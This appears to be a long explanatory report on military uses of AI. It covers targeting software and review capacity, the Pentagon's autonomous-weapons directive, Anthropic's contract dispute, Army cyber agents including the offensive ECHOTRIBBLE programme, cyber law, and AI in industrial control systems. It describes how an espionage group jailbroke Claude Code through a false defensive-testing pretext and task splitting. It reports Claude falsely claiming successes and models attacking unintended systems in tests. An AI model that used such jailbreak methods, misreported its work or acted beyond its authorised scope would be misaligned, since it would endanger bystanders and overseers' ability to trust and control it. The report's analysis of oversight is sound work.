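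The third stage of a damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage, but other sources said both could have run at the same time. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that, no matter who or what made the decision, the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without that check, commanders can't tell whether their tools are making such mistakes more or less common.

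### What changes when the stages are joined

Suppose an analyst uses a photograph to correctly list a building as part of a naval base. Years later the building becomes a clinic, but nobody updates the record. Maven still shows the building on its map as a military site, and the ranking software scores it as one. Another function finds a ship within range and proposes a missile. The officer who must approve the strike sees a named military target with exact coordinates, a priority and a weapon ready to use. Each later step correctly processed the outdated record, so the officer sees no inconsistency and no sign that the classification rests on someone's judgment of an old photograph.

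A language model could make it harder to see how old the evidence is. If it condenses a file into two sentences and leaves out the date of the photograph, the officer won't see the one detail that might have prompted a question.

If the systems had been separate, an analyst copying the target into another program might have looked at the image again. But manual transfers were a poor safeguard, since tired staff could also copy an error or lose a correction. Connecting systems can also prevent errors. If the surveillance tool that detected the changes in Minab had been connected to the database, the school might have been removed from the target list.

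Reviewers also have less time, because software can prepare targets faster than a force can train people to check them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the windows for review are "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, could make approval a formality.

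### One day of review in numbers

In this example, 20 reviewers each work ten hours, for a total of 12,000 minutes. One record in fifty is outdated. A full check, in which a reviewer opens the original sources and compares old and new imagery, takes 30 minutes and catches nine out of ten outdated records. Reviewers who approve targets without a full check catch none. These figures are invented, but the daily totals of 400 targets for an ordinary day and 1,000 for the first day are close to the campaign's real pace.

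| Targets | Reviewers | Average minutes per target | Outdated records | Outdated records that reach a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 30 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 2.0 |

On the ordinary day, reviewers fully check every target. On the busy day, they can fully check only 400 of the 1,000. If they choose at random, they examine on average eight of the 20 outdated records and catch 7.2, and the other 12.8 lead to mistaken strikes. The busy day has two and a half times as many targets as the ordinary day but 16 times as many mistaken strikes, because 600 targets don't get a full check.

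Hiring 30 more reviewers would restore the earlier error rate. A cheaper fix is to have software flag the oldest records. If it flags 300 of the 1,000, including all 20 outdated ones, the original 20 reviewers can check the flagged records first and let only two errors through. This is a good use of automation, but it works only if commanders wait for the checks. According to CNN's sources, commanders went ahead in Minab although there were alerts.

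Analysts prepare many fixed targets years ahead, so in practice the reviews are not all done in one day. This early work helps if someone rechecks the targets close to the strike, because a site may have changed since it was approved.

### Directive 3000.09 and the last stage

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, applies near the end of the kill chain. The January 2023 version covers any weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets rules for testing and training.

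Most autonomous weapons also need senior review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect crewed ships from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities.

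A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets that an operator has selected, and it generally needs no senior review. The directive allows the weapon's software to find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select each target or group of targets.

Maven may fall outside the directive because it is planning software, not a weapon. If lawyers treated Maven and a missile as one weapon system, the officer's approval would probably make it semi-autonomous. Either way, software could propose, locate and rank the target and choose the missile without triggering the senior review. The requirement for "appropriate" judgment also covers semi-autonomous weapons, but it sets no minimum time or standard of evidence, so an officer who approves a target in ten seconds has still selected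 it.

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. Armed forces have used computers to plan strikes for decades, and senior officials could not review every database that contributes to a target list. A flexible standard also suits a ship's crew facing a missile better than a fixed review period. But it has the same weakness as the promise about Agent Network, because a person can "select" a target by only confirming the software's result.

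OpenAI still cited the January 2023 text in its early 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. The text is department policy rather than statute, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. The number of weapons it must cover is likely to grow. In September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's drone efforts. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

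International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the text covers only weapons that both select and attack targets by themselves, it will not apply to software like Maven either.

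### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about the same last stage of the kill chain. Its July 2025 contract barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a renegotiation, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop those limits and accept "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. It did not object to Claude's use in intelligence analysis or planning, so its limits did not affect most of Maven's reported work in Iran.

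Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based the weapons limit on reliability. In a February 2026 statement, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them and that using them would endanger soldiers and civilians. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. His claim is about current technology, so testing could in principle overturn it. It is plausible, because agents perform unevenly from task to task and nobody is there to catch an autonomous weapon's failures.

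The Pentagon argued that laws and its own policies already govern the use of force, and that a private supplier should not add further restrictions. Officials also said they did not want to field weapons that operate without human involvement, so the disagreement was largely about who gets to set the limit. The Pentagon's argument is a strong one, because voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a commander can't pause an operation to ask whether a vendor approves. But "lawful" is a loose limit, since US law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons and the directive permits them after review.

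Officials also worried about depending on one supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", because adding a model to a classified network takes a lot of work. The government argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic denied that it could alter or switch off Claude once the military had it running. Even if that is right, every vendor still shapes its models' behaviour through training before delivery, which is a better argument for using several vendors than for excluding one.

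When the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also told federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) noted reports that the military used Claude in the attack on Iran despite that order. The six-month transition makes this less contradictory, but it was still odd to call a product a security risk while relying on it in a war.

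OpenAI reached an agreement within days. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, with a clause barring its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also said that its models would run only in the cloud, under its own safety controls and with cleared OpenAI staff involved. OpenAI argued that a cloud-only service could not power a weapon that has to work without a connection. That is a practical barrier for a drone whose radio link is jammed, but not for software that sends commands over a working network. The clause is weaker than Anthropic's limit because it would loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, while Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place until the company agreed to change it.

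The courts have split over two parallel designations of Anthropic. In August, a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Neither court decided whether a language model is reliable enough to direct a weapon. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

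## The Army's cyber agents and the law on offensive cyber operations

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyberspace capabilities, so software that breaks into computers does not need the senior review that a comparable drone would. The US Army is already building agents for cyber operations. Task Force Lexington trains them to do the jobs of cyber specialists, Project Griffin is buying agents that respond to intrusions, and the ECHOTRIBBLE programme is meant to produce agents that carry out cyberattacks.

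### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command defends the Army's networks and hacks those of its adversaries. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, revealed an AI task force in August 2026, four months after setting it up, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. Its eight to ten soldiers and civilians build agents for particular jobs on a cyber team, such as data engineer or host analyst, who looks for signs of intrusion on individual machines. They took about 45 days to create and train agents that mimicked human workflows. By August the command had 17 teams searching the Pentagon's network every day, which Eubank described as agentic and cyber protection elements. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October that the task force had since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection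 Team of agents.

New agents start in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm, and people watch, correct and retrain them. According to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control*, an agent also needs a job qualification before it goes on supervised missions. It then moves to the Army's part of the real network, where human operators check its work before the agent and operators take on another task. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board decides which routine tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

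Eubank said in October that all of this work still had a human in the loop, and that every team of agents checked in with a human team daily. A daily check-in gives humans much less control than approving each action in advance. It may be enough for an agent that only reads logs, but not for one that changes settings, and Eubank's public remarks don't distinguish between the two.

He also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". He did not define straying or say how many tasks the agents had done, so it is hard to tell how reassuring the claim is. If an agent strays on a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A record of 300 clean tasks is therefore compatible with an agent that strays once in every 100, and it would take about 30,000 clean tasks to rule out anything worse than once in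 10,000. These figures assume that the tasks are similar and that the agent does not change, but the task force retrains Lexington's agents when they make mistakes.

The plan is to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", much as a new recruit earns more freedom. Loosening restrictions gradually is better than doing it suddenly, but a clean record under tight restrictions mostly shows how an agent behaves under them, especially if a supervisor catches its errors before they have any effect. The board would learn more by running agents in the sandbox with the looser permissions it is considering, and by setting them tasks where the shortest route to the goal breaks a rule.

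There is pressure to loosen the rules quickly. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Ceder gives no details of the work or its quality. If the comparison holds and checking the work takes a tenth as long as a person would take to do it, a reviewer would need about 18 days to check two days of the agent's output. After the Army's planning exercise in April, Eubank told Breaking Defense that the biggest lesson was the need to decide how much risk to accept from agents. In August he said that people still made all of those decisions.

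Which models the agents use is not public. Eubank said the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. Evidence about how frontier models misbehave may therefore not apply directly to Lexington. Weaker models may be less able to get around restrictions, but they are also likely to make more ordinary mistakes.

### What Project Griffin asks for

Project Griffin came out of that April exercise. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes how 14 technology executives worked through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific, in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, drew about 20 possible capabilities from the exercise and cut them to three, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions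 To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. Griffin is one of the three. The others are Panoptic Junction, an existing system that detects threats and that the Army wants to make capable of taking action, and agents that probe the Army's own defences.

Griffin's product is the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. The Army's network sensors produce more alerts than analysts can read. IRON is supposed to separate real threats from false alarms and respond through security tools the Army already has, such as Microsoft Defender. Its agents may issue seven kinds of command, from temporary firewall blocks to vulnerability patches.

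Pugh said the agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and acknowledged open questions of policy and law. But in the solicitation text in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the Army requests an autonomous system that isolates machines or blocks traffic once suspicious activity meets set thresholds. How autonomous the system is in practice will depend on where administrators set those thresholds.

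More than 100 companies sent proposals. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, for a combined $2.6 million (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). World Wide Technology is working with the firm Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. The sum is small because this is a pilot. The Army does not appear to have published any results from it.

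### Four controls and their limits

DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists the controls bidders must provide: adjustable confidence thresholds, a complete audit trail, a "master kill switch" and an "undo" function.

A confidence threshold stops the agent from acting on weak evidence. Administrators can set different thresholds for different responses, so that the agent might briefly block an address on suspicion but isolate a headquarters computer only when it is nearly certain. Setting a threshold is difficult because real intrusions are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sensors raise 10,000 alerts in a day and intruders cause 20 of them. At a low threshold, the agent acts on 18 of those 20 and on 1% of the 9,980 false alarms, so about 100 of the machines it acts on, or 85%, are harmless. At a higher threshold, it acts on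 only one false alarm in 2,000, or about five machines, but it might catch only 12 of the intruders.

| Threshold | Intrusions acted on | Intrusions missed | Harmless machines interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 2 | 100 |
| High | 12 | 8 | 5 |

How well the threshold works also depends on how accurate the score is. A model that assigns 95% confidence may be right much less often than that, and an intruder who behaves like an ordinary user will get a low score wherever the threshold is set.

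The audit trail lets investigators reconstruct a mistake afterwards and may deter an operator from misusing the system, but it does not block an action as it happens. The solicitation calls for a trail of service tickets that the system creates and updates for every action. If the agent writes those tickets, they will contain any mistakes it makes about its own work. Logs from the firewall or the antivirus tool would be a better record because they show the commands those tools received.

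The stop switch must halt pending autonomous actions at the higher tiers of response within seconds. It would help with a slow sequence, such as an agent patching a thousand machines one after another. It cannot undo a command that a firewall has already carried out, and somebody has to notice the problem before pressing it. Pressing it also turns off part of the defence, so an enemy might try to make the agents behave so oddly that their own commander shuts them down.

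The undo function reverses a command, but not necessarily its effects. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, gave an example in Lawrence (2026), *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*. An infantryman in a firefight depends on a radio at the far end of the network. If an agent's configuration change cuts the link, an administrator might restore it two minutes later, but the soldier will have been unable to call for help in the meantime. Stanton suggested first trying changes on a digital twin, a software copy of the network that can be used to forecast what they would break.

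None of the four controls deals with an attack on the agents themselves. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worried that vulnerable agents moving around the network would make the network easier to attack. An intruder who took over an agent would inherit its permission to isolate machines. The seven-command limit would still help, because it restricts what the intruder could do with the agent even if the agent is deceived.

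### ECHOTRIBBLE and the move to attack

Officials told Axios that the April exercise concerned defence, not attack (*Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). The Army was planning for attack separately. In October, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described documents about ECHOTRIBBLE that Army Cyber Command had sent to possible contractors. The programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and its agents would find their own way through computer systems to "neutralize" targets. That could mean disabling a target temporarily or permanently, or deleting something from it.

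Stanciuc (2026) examined public records covering some of this in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work on networks with no outside connection. In an example on the Army's slides, the software lands on a laptop, finds nearby devices and runs copies of itself on them. Companies submitted 65 papers. Five companies presented in early October, and the assessors picked one, which the Army has not named. According to the slides, a prototype was due about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. That date looks optimistic, since the contract was still to come in October.

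Military code that copies itself was already a danger before AI agents. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, and it spread to companies and hospitals around the world without any language model. But a conventional program spreads by methods its programmers wrote in advance, which other engineers can find by reading the code, while an agent works out its methods as it goes. An expert whom Stanciuc quotes described the problem this way: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?"

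David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". He pointed to cases in which AI systems knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets, as several companies' models did during tests in 2026. Krueger is not a neutral observer, because he founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but the incidents he mentions did happen. They do not show how often an ECHOTRIBBLE agent would act outside its scope, because the Army has not said which model it will use or what limits it will set.

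### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

The best public evidence of what agents can do in a real offensive operation comes from an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. The attackers broke into a small number of them.

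Claude is trained to refuse such work. The group deliberately got around this by falsely claiming to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests and by giving the model small tasks that each looked innocent on their own.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. They approved the move from looking at a target to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. The percentage measures labour and is weak evidence of who controlled the operation, because someone who makes only five decisions can still determine whom to attack and how far to go.

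Claude also reported successes that had not happened. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the error rate may well have fallen. The same fault could lead a military commander to send in aircraft because an agent wrongly reported that it had disabled an air-defence computer.

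Anthropic is almost the only source for these figures, and it published few technical details that outsiders could use to check them. It could see its own model's activity clearly, but had a poorer view of what the group did elsewhere. The most useful detail for the Army may be that an espionage group with little concern for its victims still wanted a person to approve each move deeper into a network. If "minimal human oversight" means that ECHOTRIBBLE agents would make those moves without such approval, the Army would be delegating more than the group did.

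### Who can authorise a US operation

The latest US cyber strategy pledges to adopt agentic AI for "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security. Whether anyone may use these agents in a given attack depends on several layers of law and policy, all written with human operators in mind.

Section 394 of Title 10, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, requires the secretary of defense to prepare forces for cyber operations and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized to do so". It covers clandestine operations and operations outside any war. Under the definitions in FindLaw's version of the section, a clandestine operation must be part of a plan approved or directed by the president or the secretary, defend against attacks on the United States, or support information operations. Congress also classed clandestine operations as traditional military activities,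 so they do not need the presidential finding required for a covert action by an intelligence agency. The section does not require a person to carry out each step, nor does it give software any authority of its own.

Section 395 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive operation against a country or terrorist group with which US forces are not in open hostilities. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §395* summarises the tests for "sensitive", such as a medium or high risk of collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection. The requirement covers both offensive and defensive operations. Because the notice comes afterwards, it gives Congress no chance to stop an agent. The law applies to effects that the armed forces intend, so if an agent entered a system that nobody had meant to touch, lawyers could argue about whether this required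 notice. The secretary may still report any operation that he considers appropriate.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which President Trump signed in 2018, governs who approves offensive cyber operations. It replaced an Obama-era directive that required more consultation between agencies. The text is classified, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. The Biden administration reviewed the policy in 2022 and reportedly kept much of the delegation. It is not publicly clear whether the second Trump administration has replaced it. An authority can be well defined only if someone can describe the operation in advance, which is difficult with AI agents because their main appeal is that they can handle circumstances no one has described.

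The **standing rules of engagement**, issued by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out when US forces may use force without a special order. Commanders retain the right and duty to defend their units against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one, and their response must be necessary and proportionate. Much of the rules' guidance on cyberspace is classified. The public part assumes that a commander judges intent. A commander could perhaps define certain signals in advance as hostile and let an agent respond to them, but the commander would still be making the judgment.

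Most of Griffin's work should not raise this question, because blocking traffic on the Army's own network is an administrator's ordinary job. Under joint doctrine, however, disabling an attacker's computer outside the defended network requires a separate, properly coordinated military order. An agent with tools for both would need permissions that confine it to the Army's network.

Directive 3000.09 exempts cyberspace capabilities from its rules on human judgment, testing and senior review. Applying those rules to them would fill some of the gap. There were sensible reasons for the exemption. Much cyber work causes no physical harm, ordinary defensive software has acted automatically for decades, and cyber operations already had their own approval process. But that process focuses on the operation rather than the agent, which the directive's reviews would cover. An official can therefore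 approve an attack on one server without learning how often the agent leaves its scope in tests. The Pentagon could fix this by applying the directive's testing and review rules only to agents that act on other people's systems and decide for themselves how to reach a goal. Virus scanners would remain exempt.

### What international law adds

The law of war regulates attacks especially strictly. Forces must aim them only at military objectives and must not cause excessive harm to civilians. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by a group of legal experts, defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Copying files would not normally count as an attack, so even in wartime these rules would probably not have applied to the espionage run through Claude Code.

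Experts disagree about whether an operation that stops a computer from working but leaves it physically intact is an attack. Most of the manual's experts thought that loss of function counted as damage if someone had to replace physical parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the broader view that an operation designed to disable a computer during an armed conflict is an attack. If an agent has permission to interrupt services but not to attack, lawyers do not agree on whether it may wipe a server's software, even if a technician could reinstall it in a day. Someone has to decide this before the mission and build the decision into the agent's permissions.

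Hospitals have stronger protection, because armed forces must respect medical facilities and avoid interfering with their work, even where the interference would not amount to an attack. The Hague Conventions of 1907 separately make the territory of neutral countries inviolable. Belligerents may generally send messages over a neutral country's public telephone and telegraph lines, and the Pentagon's law of war manual applies the same idea to internet traffic. The Tallinn experts concluded that belligerents may not take control of computers in neutral territory to mount an attack from there.

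Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons. Section 396 of Title 10 also requires the secretary of defense to tell Congress the results of reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons, and to report their use within 48 hours.

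A legal reviewer can examine a missile and expect the next one to behave the same way. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions and tools, and a vendor or training team can change any of them in an afternoon. The reviewer might approve every tool separately and still not know which ones the agent will use, or where. A useful review would approve one version of the agent for a defined kind of target, and the approval would expire when the developers retrained the agent.

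### A route through a hospital

Suppose the United States is at war, and a cyber unit has orders to disable one server that the enemy's army uses to schedule fuel deliveries. The unit gives the job to an agent, which finds the direct route blocked. The agent then discovers that the company that maintains the server also works for a hospital in a neutral country, and that the hospital's network has a connection it could use. Nobody in the unit knew about the hospital when they wrote the order.

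How serious the next step is depends on what the agent does there:

| Step | Legal position | Who would have to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Send traffic over public internet lines in the neutral country | Generally lawful | Nobody new, if the order allows that routing |
| Enter the hospital's network and attack from it | Probably violates neutrality, and puts a protected facility at risk | The secretary, or a commander with delegated authority for that country; otherwise the president |
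| Change or disable the hospital's machines to clear the way | Unlawful in these circumstances | Nobody could lawfully approve it |

The second step is likely to cause trouble because it may look like routine progress to the agent. Neither the operator nor the unit's commander could approve it, since their authority covers only one server in an enemy country. The request would have to go to whoever held authority for operations in the neutral state, and outsiders cannot say exactly who that would be because NSPM-13 is classified. Military lawyers would need to see the request, and the State Department would have good reason to want a say. The answer would probably be no, with an instruction to find another way.

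Existing orders could easily state the limit. US forces already keep no-strike lists that include hospitals, and an order can forbid entry to any system outside the enemy's territory. A human operator who saw patient records would probably realise that something was wrong even if the order didn't mention hospitals, and the agent might too. But the order is only an instruction, and the agent may misread it or decide that passing through a system is different from entering it.

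The unit could turn the order into a permission by sending all of the agent's traffic through a gateway that allows connections only to approved addresses. The agent would have to stop and ask when it reached any other network. This would block the hospital route even if the agent were certain that the route was allowed. But an internet address does not reliably show who owns a machine or which country it is in, and a hospital may rent space in the same data centre as a military contractor. The list of approved addresses can also go out of date, as the targeting record for the school in Minab did.

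The gateway would work badly for the kind of agent described in the ECHOTRIBBLE documents, because once a copy is running inside a network with no outside connection, its traffic no longer passes through anything the Army controls. The limits would have to be built into each copy, in conventional code that the agent cannot rewrite. For example, the code could prevent the agent from running on a machine that doesn't match a description of the target, and could delete the copy after a fixed time. These limits are harder to build than a gateway, and if the description is wrong, nobody can correct it from outside.

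If the agent enters the hospital's network anyway and a surgery scheduling system goes down, the United States would be responsible as a state. Under the customary rules on state responsibility, a government is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their orders, and their use of software does not change that. It would have to end the intrusion and make reparation to the neutral country for the harm. To make a claim, the neutral country would first have to find out who was responsible, which a secret operation is designed to prevent.

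It would be much harder to hold a person responsible. A commander can be liable for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but an agent is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to look at what people did, such as whether the commander used an agent that had left its scope in testing or whether an operator ignored a warning. Military law punishes dereliction of duty, so a careless decision could lead to charges. If everyone followed the procedure and the agent still went through the hospital's network, there might be no one to charge. The hospital could not easily sue either, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, the main route for claims against the US government, excludes harm that arises in a foreign country.

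The practical remedy is to assign responsibility before the mission. One named officer could certify the agent's scope and another its test results, and both signatures could be stored with the log. This would make it harder for each office to assume that another had checked, without punishing anyone for an unforeseeable fault.

### Speed and authority

Commanders have a serious argument for letting agents act without waiting for human approval. Anthropic observed Claude making thousands of requests during the espionage campaign, often several in a second, and defenders who hold a meeting about every alert will lose to attacks at that speed. Stanton said that attackers can now chain vulnerabilities that each look insignificant, and that the number of previously unknown flaws has grown tenfold. He concluded that static defences will fail. Eubank told Axios that if AI only augments people,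 "we're going to be more behind than we believe." Requiring approval may also add little judgment when one person approves hundreds of blocks an hour.

For defence of the Army's own network, this argument is persuasive when the action is brief and easy to reverse. Wrongly blocking an office computer for five minutes loses someone five minutes of work, but waiting for an analyst may give an intruder time to spread. A wrong block could do more harm when the machine carries traffic for troops in combat, which is why Stanton refuses to let anyone release an agent on his network without understanding what it does. Administrators can let agents act freely on ordinary office machines and require approval for anything that supports a unit in contact with the enemy.

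Speed is a weaker reason for autonomy in attack than in defence. The attacker usually chooses the time, and a commander can approve a known target days ahead. The agent may then carry out the approved steps as fast as it can. It has to wait only when it meets something the order did not cover, and the hospital is a good example of why a person should review those cases. Waiting an hour would let the enemy's fuel deliveries continue for that hour, whereas going ahead may bring a neutral country into the dispute and interrupt surgery.

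Two cases are harder. In the first, an agent inside a disconnected network cannot ask for instructions, so the commander must decide in advance whether it should stop or carry on if something unexpected happens. Stopping may waste months of work spent getting inside. In the second, an enemy server is directing an attack that is under way. A commander might reasonably authorise an agent to disrupt the server at once, provided that it is on an approved list and the disruption is temporary. But attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so the server could belong to someone else, such as a hospital.

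## Agents and industrial control systems

An industrial control system is a set of computers that runs a physical process such as generating power, treating water or supplying fuel. Engineers call this equipment operational technology, to distinguish it from office information technology. Military bases depend on it for electricity, drinking water, heating and aircraft fuel, and most US bases draw their power from the civilian grid. An agent could therefore halt a base's operations without access to weapons, either because the base let it run this equipment and it did so badly, or because an enemy used it to break in.

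### How a control network works

At an airbase, for example, a sensor measures the level in a fuel tank. A programmable logic controller (a small, rugged computer) reads the sensor many times a second and opens or closes the valves. Staff watch the level on a control-room screen, where they can change settings such as the point at which filling stops. A separate safety system, with its own sensor, cuts off the pump if the fuel rises too high. Engineers keep this system independent so that a fault in the controller doesn't disable it too.

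Timing matters much more in industrial control than in office work. Suppose a tank has room for 1,200 litres, a pump adds 20 litres a second, and the flow stops ten seconds after a command to close the valve. If the valve stays open, the tank will be full in a minute. A conventional controller reacts almost at once and stops the flow with room for about 1,000 litres left. An agent that needs 30 seconds to read the data, reason and send a command stops the flow after 40 seconds, which is still in time. If that command fails and the agent has to repeat the process, the flow stops after 70 seconds and 200 litres spill.

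Plants also keep equipment for decades. Many older controllers carry out any correctly formatted command because their designers assumed that only trusted staff could reach them. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, notes that testing or upgrading these systems can interrupt essential services, so operators put it off. Some damage is also permanent, such as a burnt-out generator, which no backup can restore.

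### An agent as plant operator

The main official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. It is voluntary and addresses the owners of critical infrastructure in general, with no separate rules for military bases.

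The agencies' firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and that a language model can produce plausible but false information. By that standard, an agent at the fuel tank should not decide whether a high-level alarm is genuine.

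The agencies see uses for AI elsewhere in a plant. They arrange these uses by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial site into layers, from the machinery up to the business network. The middle column applies the model to the airbase.

| Level | At the airbase | Uses of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level sensors, valves, pumps | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers that work the valves | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or help keep the process in a safe state |
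| 2 | Control-room screens | Predictive models that warn of early equipment faults |
| 3 | Records and supervision for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse plant data |

Language models typically work on data that has already left the plant. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no persistent connection back in. An agent without a route to the controllers can't send them commands, but it can still give bad advice, and a technician who trusts it may close the wrong valve.

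For AI that does control equipment, CISA recommends human intervention points, checks against other sensors, and a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, which makes human intervention hard to rely on in fast processes. An operator who had to approve closing the fuel valve could use up most of the available minute. Human approval works better for slow decisions, such as when to take a pump out of service, and fast ones are best left to the conventional controller.

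There is a reasonable case for giving agents more to do, because many utilities are short of staff and an agent could compare a strange reading with 20 years of maintenance records at any hour. Models have also improved greatly since December 2025, so the agencies' doubts about reliability may be less warranted now. But a safety function has to meet a much higher standard than most software. IEC 61508, an international standard for such systems, allows a system at the lowest grade to fail at most once in every ten times it is needed, at the next grade once in 100 and at the third once in 1,000. An agent would have to handle about 3,000 realistic emergencies without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets the third grade.

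Ordinary tests of agents don't measure safety in industrial plants well, because an agent can complete its task and stop the plant in the process. Ho designed a pilot benchmark for this problem in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*. Four models look for security flaws in simulations of a web application and a water-treatment plant, within a fixed time limit. The benchmark measures whether they make useful progress while keeping the service available. However, its agents are security testers, and two scenarios are far too few to give an error rate that a plant engineer could use.

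### An agent as attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how well agents attack a simulated industrial network. It uses cyber ranges, which are artificial networks with vulnerabilities that experts arranged into a chain of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network and has 32 steps. Another, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology. The agent starts with access to the network and has to work out for itself how to reach the end.

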